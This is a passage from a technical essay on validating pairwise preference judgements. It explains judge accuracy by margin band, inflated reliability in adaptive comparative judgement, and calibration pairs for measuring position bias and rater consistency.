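Waheed and colleagues then removed the pairs on which the raters disagreed, which made the test even easier. They also ran their judges on VideoAutoArena, which uses human votes on outputs that nobody had deliberately made worse. The table gives each judge's accuracy when it explains its reasoning before voting.

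| Judge | Pairs rated 2 and 3 | VideoAutoArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2% | 54.9% |
| VideoJudge-3B | 89.5% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0% | 75.3% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 93.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.5% | 89.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right 85% of the time on the supposedly difficult pairs but did little better than guessing on VideoAutoArena. The judges' scores span 9 points on one test and 35 on the other. Two outputs with adjacent ratings can still differ clearly in quality, so a designer who wants close pairs should run a pilot to check that raters disagree about them.

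### Reporting accuracy by margin

A validation study can avoid most of these problems by dividing its pairs into bands by margin and reporting each band separately:

1. Collect pairs across the whole range of margins, with plenty from models as similar as those the judge will have to compare.
2. Assign pairs to bands using information that comes from neither the judge nor the votes in the test. This could be the gap between the two models' Bradley-Terry scores on other prompts, or votes from a separate group of raters.
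3. For each band, report how often the judge matches an individual rater and how often two raters match each other on the same pairs.
4. Treat ties the same way in both figures, and give the number of pairs and the share of ties.

In the opening example, this would show that judge B scores 50% at a margin of 1, where two raters agree 61% of the time, even though it matches judge A at a margin of 3.

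The human figure matters because a low score for the judge may only mean that the votes are noisy. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used such a comparison. It found 36 judges whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human judgements, but only 27 that reached the human range when it compared kappas. Its benchmark was an average kappa of 0.801 between people, calculated over 1,994 items. A single kappa for all items can still hide poor results on the difficult ones. (How often raters repeat their own votes sets a further limit on what any judge can achieve.)

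The judge's agreement with raters and the raters' agreement with each other should both be calculated from single votes. At a margin of 1, a perfect judge matches one rater 73% of the time and the majority of three raters 82% of the time. Two raters agree 61% of the time, so comparing that figure with the 82% would overstate the judge's advantage over a human rater.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) is one of the few studies that report results by band. It compared a judge with raters on pairs of written arguments and estimated the probability that the judge did at least as well as one of the raters at between 0.82 and 0.86 in all three bands. The probability was slightly lower where the gap was large, because raters were more consistent there and so harder to match.

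That is encouraging, but the bands came from the judge's own earlier votes. A pair goes into the small-gap band if the judge misses a real difference, and into the large-gap band if it strongly prefers the wrong argument, so the results don't show how the judge performs on pairs that people find close. The judge's stated confidence isn't a safe substitute either, because on about 75% of the ties that Yu and colleagues recorded, the judge was more than 95% confident in both of its contradictory answers.

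Bands based on a few human votes are imprecise too. At a margin of 0.5, three raters will vote unanimously about 30% of the time, so a band of unanimous pairs will include many close ones. Collecting more votes per pair reduces this problem. Each band also needs enough pairs. With 100 independent pairs and a true agreement rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way, and narrowing that to 5 points takes about 370 pairs.

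Dividing the results by factors other than margin is also useful. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) argues that two judges with similar overall accuracy may fail for different reasons, and profiles seven judges under up to eight conditions, including changes in length and swapped outputs. Close pairs are worth splitting by whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter output, since a judge that simply favours length will do well on the first group and badly on the second.

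The bands also matter when researchers use a judge's error rates to correct its win rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that raw votes from a judge can put Chatbot Arena models in the wrong order, and that a correction based on human votes for 10% of the pairs can improve the ranking. Suppose raters prefer a new model on 60% of close pairs, and the judge matches their votes 60% of the time whichever model they prefer. The judge will then report a win rate of

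0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

Correcting for the judge's accuracy of 60% recovers the true win rate, which is also 60%. If the researchers had instead measured the judge's accuracy on far pairs and found 95%, the corrected win rate would still be 52%.

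## Reliability figures when earlier votes choose the next pair

Raters look too consistent when a study shows them only pairs that are far apart in quality. Choosing close pairs can also inflate the reliability figure if software uses earlier votes to decide which pairs are close. The software then uses the same votes to choose the pairs and to calculate the scores, so a statistic meant to show how far the scores can be trusted may rise even when the raters are guessing. Researchers in school assessment identified this problem while looking for a faster way to grade essays.

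### Adaptive comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners grade student work by voting on pairs instead of giving marks, and each piece gets a Bradley-Terry score. Adaptive comparative judgement uses the scores so far to choose the next pairs.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, which used an algorithm that Alastair Pollitt had helped develop. Twenty-eight raters cast 3,416 votes on 357 design portfolios, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round. In the next three rounds it matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as a Swiss chess tournament does. After that it re-estimated the scores every round and looked for pairs whose scores differed by about 0.67, where the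 better portfolio should win two votes in three. A vote on such a pair carries about 90% as much information as a vote on an evenly matched pair.

The trial stopped after 17 rounds with a reported reliability of 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Both figures are very high for school assessment.

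### What the reliability figure measures

The figure is called scale separation reliability. It estimates the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences in quality:

reliability = (V − E) / V

Here V is the variance of the fitted scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so V was about 9 and E was about 0.45. This gives a reliability of 0.95.

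The statistic can work well. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, split the raters in each of 26 assessments into two halves and fitted scores separately for each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores was close to the statistic's value for the whole assessment.

But V and E both depend on the fitted scores. The standard error of an essay's score is one divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over its votes, and p is calculated from the scores. If the scores are too spread out, V is too large. If the software also keeps choosing pairs whose fitted scores are close, p(1 − p) stays near its maximum and E stays small.

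### How a lucky win becomes a lasting lead

Imagine 100 essays of exactly equal quality, and raters who toss a coin for every vote.

1. In the first round, the software pairs the essays at random. Fifty win and fifty lose.
2. From then on, it pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, because their scores are close.
3. Each vote between two first-round winners can change their order, but it gives no information about whether they are better than the first-round losers.
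4. The only votes that connect the two groups are the 50 from the first round, and the winners won all of them.

The gap that best fits these votes is infinite. With random pairs, about half of the later votes would be between a first-round winner and a first-round loser, and each side would win half of them. After ten rounds, the first-round winners would have won only about 59% of their votes against the losers. That corresponds to a gap of less than 0.4, which would keep shrinking with more rounds.

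Real matching rules are less strict. An essay that wins and then loses can be paired with one that loses and then wins, so the groups stay connected through the middle of the scale. But essays near the top are rarely paired with essays near the bottom, and the distance between them is a sum of small gaps, each estimated from a few votes. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, point out that when two strong essays are paired, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent makes it look even stronger.

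They also show that the same votes produce the same scores whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively. Adaptive matching only makes votes that produce extreme scores more likely. An analyst who looks only at the fitted scores therefore can't tell whether adaptive matching made them more extreme.

### Tests with random votes and real essays

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive matching can greatly inflate the reliability statistic. They got values above 0.8 even from random data, which contain no true differences, so the reliability should be zero. A value of 0.8 means that the variance of the scores is five times the variance their standard errors imply, though in this case all of it is noise.

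Pollitt objected that these simulations didn't represent real data. The objection was reasonable because the inflation depends on how much the essays truly differ in quality. But Pollitt's own simulations took their estimate of a realistic spread from earlier adaptive studies, and the dispute was about whether those studies had exaggerated it.

In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) used 150 English essays from GCSE exams, which students in England take at 16. One group of examiners voted on adaptive pairs and a different group on random pairs. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design, which showed nearly every possible pair once. The adaptive software did not choose these pairs, so the results can be used to measure how much adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread of scores.

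| Votes used | Votes per essay | Standard deviation of scores | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 4.65 | 0.97, or 0.84 after correction |
| Random pairs | 13.3 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| All votes combined | 31.3 | 1.52 | |

(The reliability figures are from the final analysis. The 2017 version gave 0.97, 0.82 and 0.70.)

An essay one standard deviation above another should win 99% of votes against it on the adaptive scale, but only 82% on the combined scale. Hamilton and Tawn also find it odd that the adaptive votes alone gave a higher reliability than all the votes together, since more data should make scores more reliable.

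Adaptive matching may still have helped. By the usual formula relating reliability to test length, raising reliability from 0.72 to 0.84 with random pairs would take about twice as many votes. But the two groups of examiners may also have differed in skill, and the scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one.

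The adaptive software in this study started with random pairs and moved gradually towards close ones, so a random start isn't enough to prevent the inflation.

### Wider gaps and more rounds

The company behind the original software, Digital Assess, found a similar problem in essays for the International Baccalaureate. Kimbell reports that the reliability was 0.95, but when two groups of raters assessed the same essays separately, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.64. If 0.95 had been right, the correlation should have been about that high too. (The groups may also have valued different things, which a reliability figure from one group can't reveal.)

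Rangel-Smith and Lynch then simulated assessments of 100 items over 40 rounds. The inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and faded as votes accumulated. It was also worse when raters were inconsistent. They recommended a gap of at least 1.5 to 2.5 between paired items, instead of 0.67, and at least 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5, or 12 for a gap of 2.5, before anyone relies on the statistic. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds was sensible, but asked whether adaptive matching was still worthwhile.

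Adaptive matching saves more votes when the items differ more widely. Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic. If scores follow a bell curve with that spread, a vote on a random pair carries on average half as much information as a vote on a pair with equal scores. Pairing items whose scores differ by 1.5 raises this to 60%, which would reduce the votes needed by about a sixth. A difference of 2.5 lowers it to 28%, which is worse than random pairing. In the developers' simulations with highly consistent raters, adaptive matching reached a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random matching.

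The software now belongs to RM Education, which adopted the recommendations. RM Compare's *Adaptivity* tells customers that most sessions reach very high confidence in about 10 to 12 rounds. With a gap of 1.5, that would be too few rounds to trust the reliability figure.

### Fixed reference sets

In *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022) tested a different solution, which is to pair new essays only with essays whose scores are already fixed. Raters first vote on a set of reference essays, with pairs chosen mostly at random, and the analyst fixes the resulting scores. The software then pairs each new essay with a reference essay from the middle of the scale. It estimates the new essay's score, pairs the essay with the reference essay whose score is closest to that estimate, and repeats this until the estimate is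 precise enough.

Raters never compare two new essays with each other, so their votes can't widen the gap between two new essays' scores that way. A new essay that wins its first vote by luck next faces a stronger opponent, whose score came from other votes, and will probably lose.

In 1,000 simulations, 20 new essays with 20 votes each had about the same spread in their estimated scores as in their true scores. But the simulated reference scores had no error, and real ones always have some. Verhavert and colleagues also placed 20 essays among 140 real reference essays, using ten votes for each of the 20. When the reference scores had a reliability of 0.91, the 20 essays' scores had a standard deviation of 2.23, close to the 2.15 from a much longer comparison. The standard deviation was 3.40 when the reference scores came from fewer votes and had a reliability of only 0.50.

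A good reference set takes many votes, about 30 per essay in this case, so the method makes sense only when a study will keep adding new items to the same scale.

### Statistical corrections and Bayesian methods

Analysts can also correct the scores afterwards. Hamilton and Tawn simulate the whole study, including the matching rule, from the fitted scores and measure how much the simulated results exaggerate the scores they started from. They subtract that exaggeration from the original scores. In tests with Swiss-style matching, this removed nearly all the bias.

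The correction requires the exact matching rule, which wasn't available for the GCSE study. For such cases, Hamilton and Tawn recommend a penalty that treats every essay as if it had also won and lost a tiny fraction of a vote against every other essay. This partly replaces the missing votes between essays with very different scores. The penalty reduced the standard deviation of the adaptive scores from 4.60 to between 1.43 and 1.91, depending on its strength. The most common penalty in the field reduced it only to 3.76.

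Bayesian methods start from a prior, an assumption about how widely scores probably vary, which limits how far one lucky win can move a score. If the prior and the Bradley-Terry model are right, the results remain valid even when the pairs depended on earlier votes. With few votes per item, though, a prior that assumes too much variation can still let the scores spread too far. *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2020) also addresses unreliable early scores, using a matching rule that accounts for their uncertainty.

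Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, used simulations to compare several ways of choosing the next pair. With low or moderate noise, the best rule picked the pair whose result was most uncertain. With the noisiest votes, a rule that chose pairs to separate the scores as clearly as possible gave better rankings. They also prove that the scores converge on the true ones if the software sometimes picks a pair at random.

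Jayasinghe and colleagues also propose a new reliability measure, which compares the spread of the estimated scores with the remaining uncertainty. It rose as the simulated rankings became more accurate. But it still relies on the votes used to choose the pairs, and one of the matching rules is designed to pick pairs that increase reliability. A study that uses such a rule needs separate votes to check the result.

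### What carries over to language models

The problem should be much smaller on a leaderboard with few models and many votes. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2, a model's score has a standard error of about 0.07 after Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, compared with about 0.6 for an essay's score after 14 votes. In HUMAINE, whose software also favoured unpredictable matchups, each of the 28 models averaged about 130 votes even in the smallest demographic group, which is enough that early luck has little influence on a score.

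A new model has few votes at first, but its opponents' scores are already precise, so the existing leaderboard works much like a reference set. Reliability isn't very informative here anyway. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and standard errors of 0.07, reliability is 0.98, even though we can't tell which of two models is better when their scores differ by 0.05.

Ranking individual outputs is much more like grading essays. A team might sample 500 answers from a model, collect ten votes on each and let software choose the pairs. If the answers all come from one model and one prompt, they probably differ less in quality than a class's essays do, which inflates the reliability statistic further. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that this statistic may be too high when the true variance is below 1. It recommends 41 votes per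 item, many more than such a project would usually collect.

### Checking the scores with other votes

Starting with random pairs makes the early scores less dependent on luck before they influence the matching. Ten random rounds would cover the period in which Rangel-Smith and Lynch found the most inflation. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies found that about ten votes per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. A study that can collect only 15 votes per output might as well use random pairs throughout.

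Held-out random pairs provide a more direct test. Before the study starts, the designer draws some pairs at random and keeps their votes out of both the matching and the fitting. At the end, the analyst compares how often the higher-scoring output wins these votes with how often the scores predict it should. (Random pairs also have other uses, so many studies will need some anyway.)

If the scores in the GCSE study follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 4.65 would mean that the higher-scoring essay wins about 92% of votes on random pairs. A standard deviation of 1.52 would mean it wins 79%. With 200 held-out votes, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these easily. If the raters had voted at random, the higher-scoring essay would win close to 50% of the held-out votes, however high the reported reliability.

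A split-half check compares the scores from two groups of raters. If both groups took part in one adaptive study, their results aren't independent, because each group's votes influenced which pairs the other group saw. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues warn that even software that only avoids repeating pairs creates some dependence. Running two separate studies with different raters, as in the International Baccalaureate test, is safer but requires many more votes. The adaptive part of the GCSE study used about 1,080 votes, so repeating it would have taken about five times as many votes as collecting a held-out set of 200.

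## Identical, near-identical and repeated pairs as a test of raters

When two raters disagree about an ordinary pair, the cause may be a small margin, a difference in taste or a rater who isn't reading. The votes alone can't separate these causes, because nobody knows the right answer. Designers can learn more by mixing in a calibration set, a group of pairs with a known relation that measure the raters and not the models. It can include:

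- identical pairs, with the same output on both sides, to find position bias and preferences that can't be real
- edited pairs, with an output beside a slightly changed copy, to find the smallest difference that raters notice
- repeated pairs, which come back later with the sides swapped, to measure how often raters give the same answer twice
- clear pairs, with one output much worse than the other, to catch raters who aren't paying attention

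The table shows how four imaginary raters would vote on average if they always had to pick a side. The repeated pairs have a margin of 1 and the clear pairs a margin of 3. In 95% of the clear pairs, the better output is also the longer one. The last column uses an edited pair, in which one copy has a few added sentences that add no information.

| Rater | Identical pairs: votes for the left | Clear pairs: votes for the better output | Swapped repeats: same output chosen | Votes for the padded copy |
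| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads carefully | 50% | 95% | 61% | Under 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always votes left | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always votes for the longer output | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Under forced choice, careful raters and raters who pick at random both split evenly on identical pairs, because there is no difference to find. Under the paired-preference standard from ASTM, a standards body, a person in a forced-choice test must pick a sample even if the pick is random. Near-identical pairs are hardly better, since a careful rater picks the better output only 52% of the time at a margin of 0.1. Neither kind of pair can measure care by itself, so a study also needs a tie option, repeated pairs or pairs with a clear difference.

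The rater who always votes for the longer output passes every test except the padded copy and has the best repeat score of all four, so high repeat consistency doesn't prove good judgement.

### Measuring position bias

Suppose raters choose the left output in 62 of 100 identical pairs. With no bias, the standard error is 5 votes, so this result is 2.4 standard errors from an even split. A split at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

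A study that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 60/40 lean, using the usual 5% test, needs about 194 votes on identical pairs:

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

194 identical pairs are too many to show one rater, so this tests the pool of raters rather than individuals. With ten identical pairs per rater, an analyst could flag anyone who picks the same side at least nine times. This rule would flag an unbiased rater 2% of the time and a rater with a 60/40 lean only 5% of the time.

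An even split in the pool can also hide biases that cancel out. If half the raters always vote left and half always vote right, the total is 50/50. The analyst should therefore check whether the split varies from rater to rater by more than chance would produce.

If raters choose the left output in 60% of identical pairs, their bias matters less as the margin between outputs grows. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the left output's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, that amount is 0.41. At a margin of 1, raters then choose the better output 80% of the time when it is on the left and 64% when it is on the right. At a margin of 3, the figures are 97% and 93%. Assigning sides at random stops the bias from favouring either model, but it also pulls win rates slightly towards 50%. At a margin of 1, the better output wins 72% of votes instead of 73%.

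When outputs are randomly assigned to sides, the analyst can also measure position bias without identical pairs. If every ordinary pair had a margin of 1, the left output would win 58% of votes, which is easy to detect with thousands of votes. Identical pairs are more useful when the sides weren't random. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, they would have shown whether position bias explained the extra wins for the output shown second.

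Asking raters about position bias is unlikely to reveal it. In an experiment recounted in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Researchers also can't assume that raters will favour a particular position. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) describes reports of people favouring the middle or the right of a row, while *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019) found no clear position bias among people tasting grapefruit juice.

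### False preferences when raters may call a tie

When raters can choose a tie, identical pairs have a correct answer. Food researchers call these placebo pairs, and most tasters wrongly state a preference. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of matching samples, such as potato chips from the same batch. When the form had a single "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it, regardless of its position in the list. When the form had two or three such options, up to 60% chose one of them.

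How often people report a preference between identical samples varies between groups. Hasegawa and colleagues gave identical juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people. The Americans reported no preference 24% of the time, and the Japanese 9%. Kim, Lee and colleagues also found that most people reported false preferences in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008).

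Many of these people probably assumed that someone who asks for a preference expects to get one. According to Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, keeping only the people who pass a placebo test often leaves 20–35% of the original sample. Their own study used unusual instructions designed to reverse that expectation, and it kept 80–90%. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, lost fewer people when some of the answers were about buying a product instead of liking it. If a change of wording can lead most of the people who would have failed to pass, one false preference is a poor reason to exclude a rater.

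Readers can see when two texts match word for word, which gives them an advantage over tasters. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight raters from a university community to score the similarity of two outputs from 1 to 5. Each rater saw two identical pairs in each of two rounds, one on overall similarity and one on meaning and form. The raters gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgements and a 4 in the other two. This shows that they were reading, but a question about similarity prompts raters to look for matches. People asked which output is better may still invent a preference between identical outputs, so a designer should measure how often this happens in a pilot.

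False preferences on identical pairs also provide a baseline for ordinary pairs. Suppose raters shown identical outputs prefer each side 35% of the time and call a tie 30% of the time. If two models also win 35% each with 30% ties, raters may not be able to tell their outputs apart. If the models instead win 45% each with 10% ties, the win rate is still 50%, but raters evidently see differences and disagree about which output is better.

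Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, warn against treating a baseline from a small sample as exact. For example, an analyst might measure a tie rate of 30% on 50 identical pairs and compare it with the rate on 200 ordinary pairs. If the analyst ignores the sampling error in the 30%, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time will give them about 38% of the time.

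### Finding the smallest difference that raters notice

Edited pairs work best as a series in which the errors become more serious. A designer can take a good output and make one copy with a misspelt word, another with a wrong date, a third with a missing step and a fourth with a reversed conclusion. Raters see each copy beside the original, with sides assigned at random, and the analyst records how often they choose the original.

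Researchers who study perception often define the threshold as the difference at which people choose correctly 75% of the time under forced choice, halfway between guessing and perfection. On the Bradley-Terry scale that is a margin of 1.1. If raters choose the original over the copy with the wrong date in 54 of 100 votes, the result is consistent with guessing, and researchers shouldn't claim that the study measures factual accuracy at that level. The problem may be the instructions or a lack of time to check facts rather than the raters.

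A rater may also notice an edit and not mind it. *Measuring Simple Preferences* describes product tests that separate whether people can tell two versions apart from which one they prefer. One format uses repeated pairs. Another combines an ordinary comparison with several triangle tests, in which a person gets three samples, two of them the same, and has to find the odd one out. Someone who guesses will be right a third of the time. If raters find the edited output in 90% of triangle tests but split evenly when asked which version is better, they can see the edit and don't care about it. Triangle tests suit short outputs because raters have to read three texts for each answer.

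Edits that don't change the content can test for a particular bias, as the padded copy does for length. Qiu and colleagues made three such pairs by taking outputs with very different content and editing both to have headings, bullet points, emphasis and the same kinds of opening and closing. Raters' average scores for overall similarity were 2.13, 2.50 and 2.63, compared with 2.13 for ordinary pairs with similarly different content. Matching formats may have made two of the pairs look more alike, but three pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

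### What repeat consistency implies

Repeat consistency, r, is how often a rater gives the same answer when the same pair comes back. Suppose the rater has a usual answer to each pair and gives it with probability q. The agreement formula for two raters then applies to the rater's own two votes:

r = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

A repeat consistency of 68% therefore implies that the rater gives the usual answer 80% of the time (q = 0.8). This assumes that there are only two possible answers, that q is the same for every pair, that the rater's taste hasn't changed and that remembering the first vote doesn't affect the second. If the sides are swapped, it also assumes that the rater has no position bias.

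The assumption that q is constant is the least realistic, because raters are surer about some pairs than others. A rater who was certain about 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest would also have a repeat consistency of 68%, but would give the usual answer only 68% of the time on average. Without the assumption, the average lies between 68% and 80%.

This range also limits how often an automatic judge can agree with raters' votes. A judge that always predicted the rater's usual answer would match at most 80% of them, so a judge's score should be compared with 80% rather than 100%.

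### Repeats after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers from a chatbot that remembers facts about them. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. They could rate either answer slightly or much better, or rate the two about the same. Ten participants rated 75 pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier ratings.

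| First vote | Same output preferred again | Repeat consistency | Implied chance of the usual answer, if constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The researchers decided that slight preferences were too inconsistent, so they tested their models only on "much better" votes. This left 291 of the 673 votes that named a winner, and it had the usual drawback of dropping weak preferences.

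The evidence for that decision is weak. The gap between 58.6% and 73.9% is only 1.4 standard errors, even if we treat the 75 repeats as independent, and they all came from ten people. The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is about 57% to 78%. Raters may also have changed some answers to "about the same", which counts as inconsistent here but is a smaller change than a reversal.

Still, 68% is low, given that a language model had picked the 15 pairs out of 100 with the largest differences related to memory for each participant. The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" votes. If repeat consistency on those votes is 73.9%, the highest accuracy any model could reach is between about 74% and 85%, so 72.8% is a better result than it looks.

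### Repeats within one session

Qiu and colleagues showed each rater three pairs a second time, with the sides reversed and at least 12 other pairs in between. Raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score changed by more than one point. Repeating an exact score on a five-point scale is harder than repeating a choice between two outputs, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 68%.

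The largest test with swapped repeats is in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. It duplicated 10% of its pairs with the sides flipped, which gave about 1,970 repeats. Three raters voted on each pair and could call a tie. On average, more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same after the flip, both for people and for GPT-4 as an automatic judge, and Watts and colleagues concluded that position bias was very low.

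This is good evidence against a strong position bias, because a rater who always voted left would have changed the verdict every time. It is weaker evidence that each person is 90% consistent, because the study took the majority of three votes as its verdict on a pair, and majorities are more consistent than single votes. If the 90% refers to majorities, and three independent raters share the same usual answer, each rater's repeat consistency could be as low as 76%. The models also ranged from GPT-4o to Llama-2 7B, which often scored at the bottom, so many of the pairs were probably far apart. Repeat consistency rises with the margin, as agreement between raters does, so a designer should draw repeats at random from the study's ordinary pairs.

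### Separating noise from taste

Comparing how often raters repeat their own answers with how often they agree with each other can show why they disagree. When votes on a pair split 60 to 40, raters who are all equally unsure will repeat their own answers 52% of the time, while raters with firm, opposing preferences will repeat theirs 100% of the time. More votes would reduce the disagreement only in the first case.

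In Qiu and colleagues' study, raters agreed with one another least about meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for form), but repeated their own scores for meaning at least as often as their other scores. They may have had settled but different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing, although 24 repeats for each question is only weak evidence of this. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a case study with a statistical model, attributing much of the disagreement to lasting differences between raters, including pairs of raters who consistently agreed or clashed, rather than to random noise.

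Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose four checks on whether a rater has a real preference to report:

- Temporal consistency: does the rater judge the same item the same way later?
- Framing consistency: does the judgement survive a change of wording that keeps the meaning?
- Order consistency: does it survive a change in the order of presentation?
- Cross-item consistency: does the rater take similar positions on different items about the same value?

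Repeating a pair with the sides swapped tests both consistency over time and side bias, so a changed answer could be due to either. Swapping the sides in only half the repeats would separate the two. A rater who always votes left will match their earlier choice 100% of the time when the sides stay the same and 0% when they are swapped, while a rater who votes at random averages 50% in both cases.

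Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to existing scores on scales of up to 100 points. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored nearly the same prompt and output twice. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons between equivalent prompts. One rater scored two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

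These are scores of single items, which can drift as a person's use of the scale changes. Votes on pairs avoid that problem, so the figures don't show how often raters would reverse a vote. They do suggest leaving some pairs out of a study, such as two routine greetings, because raters have little reason to prefer either one and a forced vote is likely to be noise.

### Whether raters notice a changed vote

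Some studies ask raters to explain their votes, partly to check that they thought about them. Wu tested whether people would notice if the explanation page showed the wrong output. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short outputs. After four of the votes, the page labeled the output the person had rejected as their choice and asked for a reason. People noticed the swap in only 9% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never noticed it.

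In one trial, the prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The person chose an output about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other output, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

The result shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the recorded vote is the one the rater meant to cast, but it doesn't show that the votes were random. The page displayed only one output, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some explanations matched the output the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the change, in many cases only afterwards. A rater can have a good reason for a vote and then forget which text they chose. Having people vote on the same pairs again would have tested directly whether their preferences were stable.

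### Traps and reference clips in speech tests

Speech researchers have built these checks into formal standards. The International Telecommunication Union's P.800 covers laboratory listening tests, and P.808 extends it to raters working online. Naderi, Cutler and Ristea (2023) explain in *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* that the related P.835 covers speech with background noise, and that P.804 adds separate qualities such as loudness and discontinuity.

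*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) describes software that adds several checks to a session of about 12 clips. A gold question uses a clip whose quality the researchers already know. A trapping question is meant to catch raters who aren't listening. When raters compare two clips, the trapping question uses the clean reference recording for both. Because the clips are identical, the correct answer is the middle of the seven-point scale, which runs from "much worse" to "much better".

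To see whether the checks worked, Naderi and Cutler ran the same test of 700 clips on five days, with different raters each time. They compared the five sets of scores using a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.71 for submissions that passed the gold question and 0.06 for those that failed it. Part of this gap is probably due to sample size, because the checks rejected only about 11% of submissions, and averages of fewer votes vary more. Naderi and Cutler caution that the unequal group sizes prevent an exact estimate of each check's effect.

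Only eight submissions across all five runs failed the trapping question. Raters had seen an example during training, which reduced failures. Naderi and Cutler cite earlier studies in which people answered more carefully simply because traps were present, so a trap that nobody fails may still be useful.

Speech tests also repeat some checks, because a rater's surroundings may get noisier during the work. In *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020), raters had to pass a new comparison test with known clips every hour. People who read long outputs get tired, so clear pairs are more useful spread throughout a session than grouped at the start.

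### How large the set should be and how to hide it

Suppose 40 raters each vote on 100 pairs. A full calibration set might look like this:

| Kind of pair | Per rater | Votes in total | What the votes can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 5 | 200 | Detect a 60/40 lean in the pool with 80% power |
| Edited, with two sizes of edit | 5 | 200 | Measure the result for each size to within 10 points |
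| Repeated | 5 | 200 | Measure repeat consistency to within 6 or 7 points |
| Clear | 10 | 400 | Screen each rater |

These figures treat all votes as independent. Raters differ from one another, so the real margins of error will be somewhat wider.

The set takes up a quarter of all votes, which is more than most researchers will want to use. Calibration pairs made up about a fifth of the session in Qiu and colleagues' study and a tenth or less in PARIKSHA. Researchers who randomize the side on which each output appears can drop the identical pairs, and they can test the edited pairs in a pilot instead, which leaves 15 pairs per rater. Cutting the clear pairs from ten to five is riskier, because 19% of raters who guess will pass if the pass mark is four out of five, compared with 5% if it is eight out of ten.

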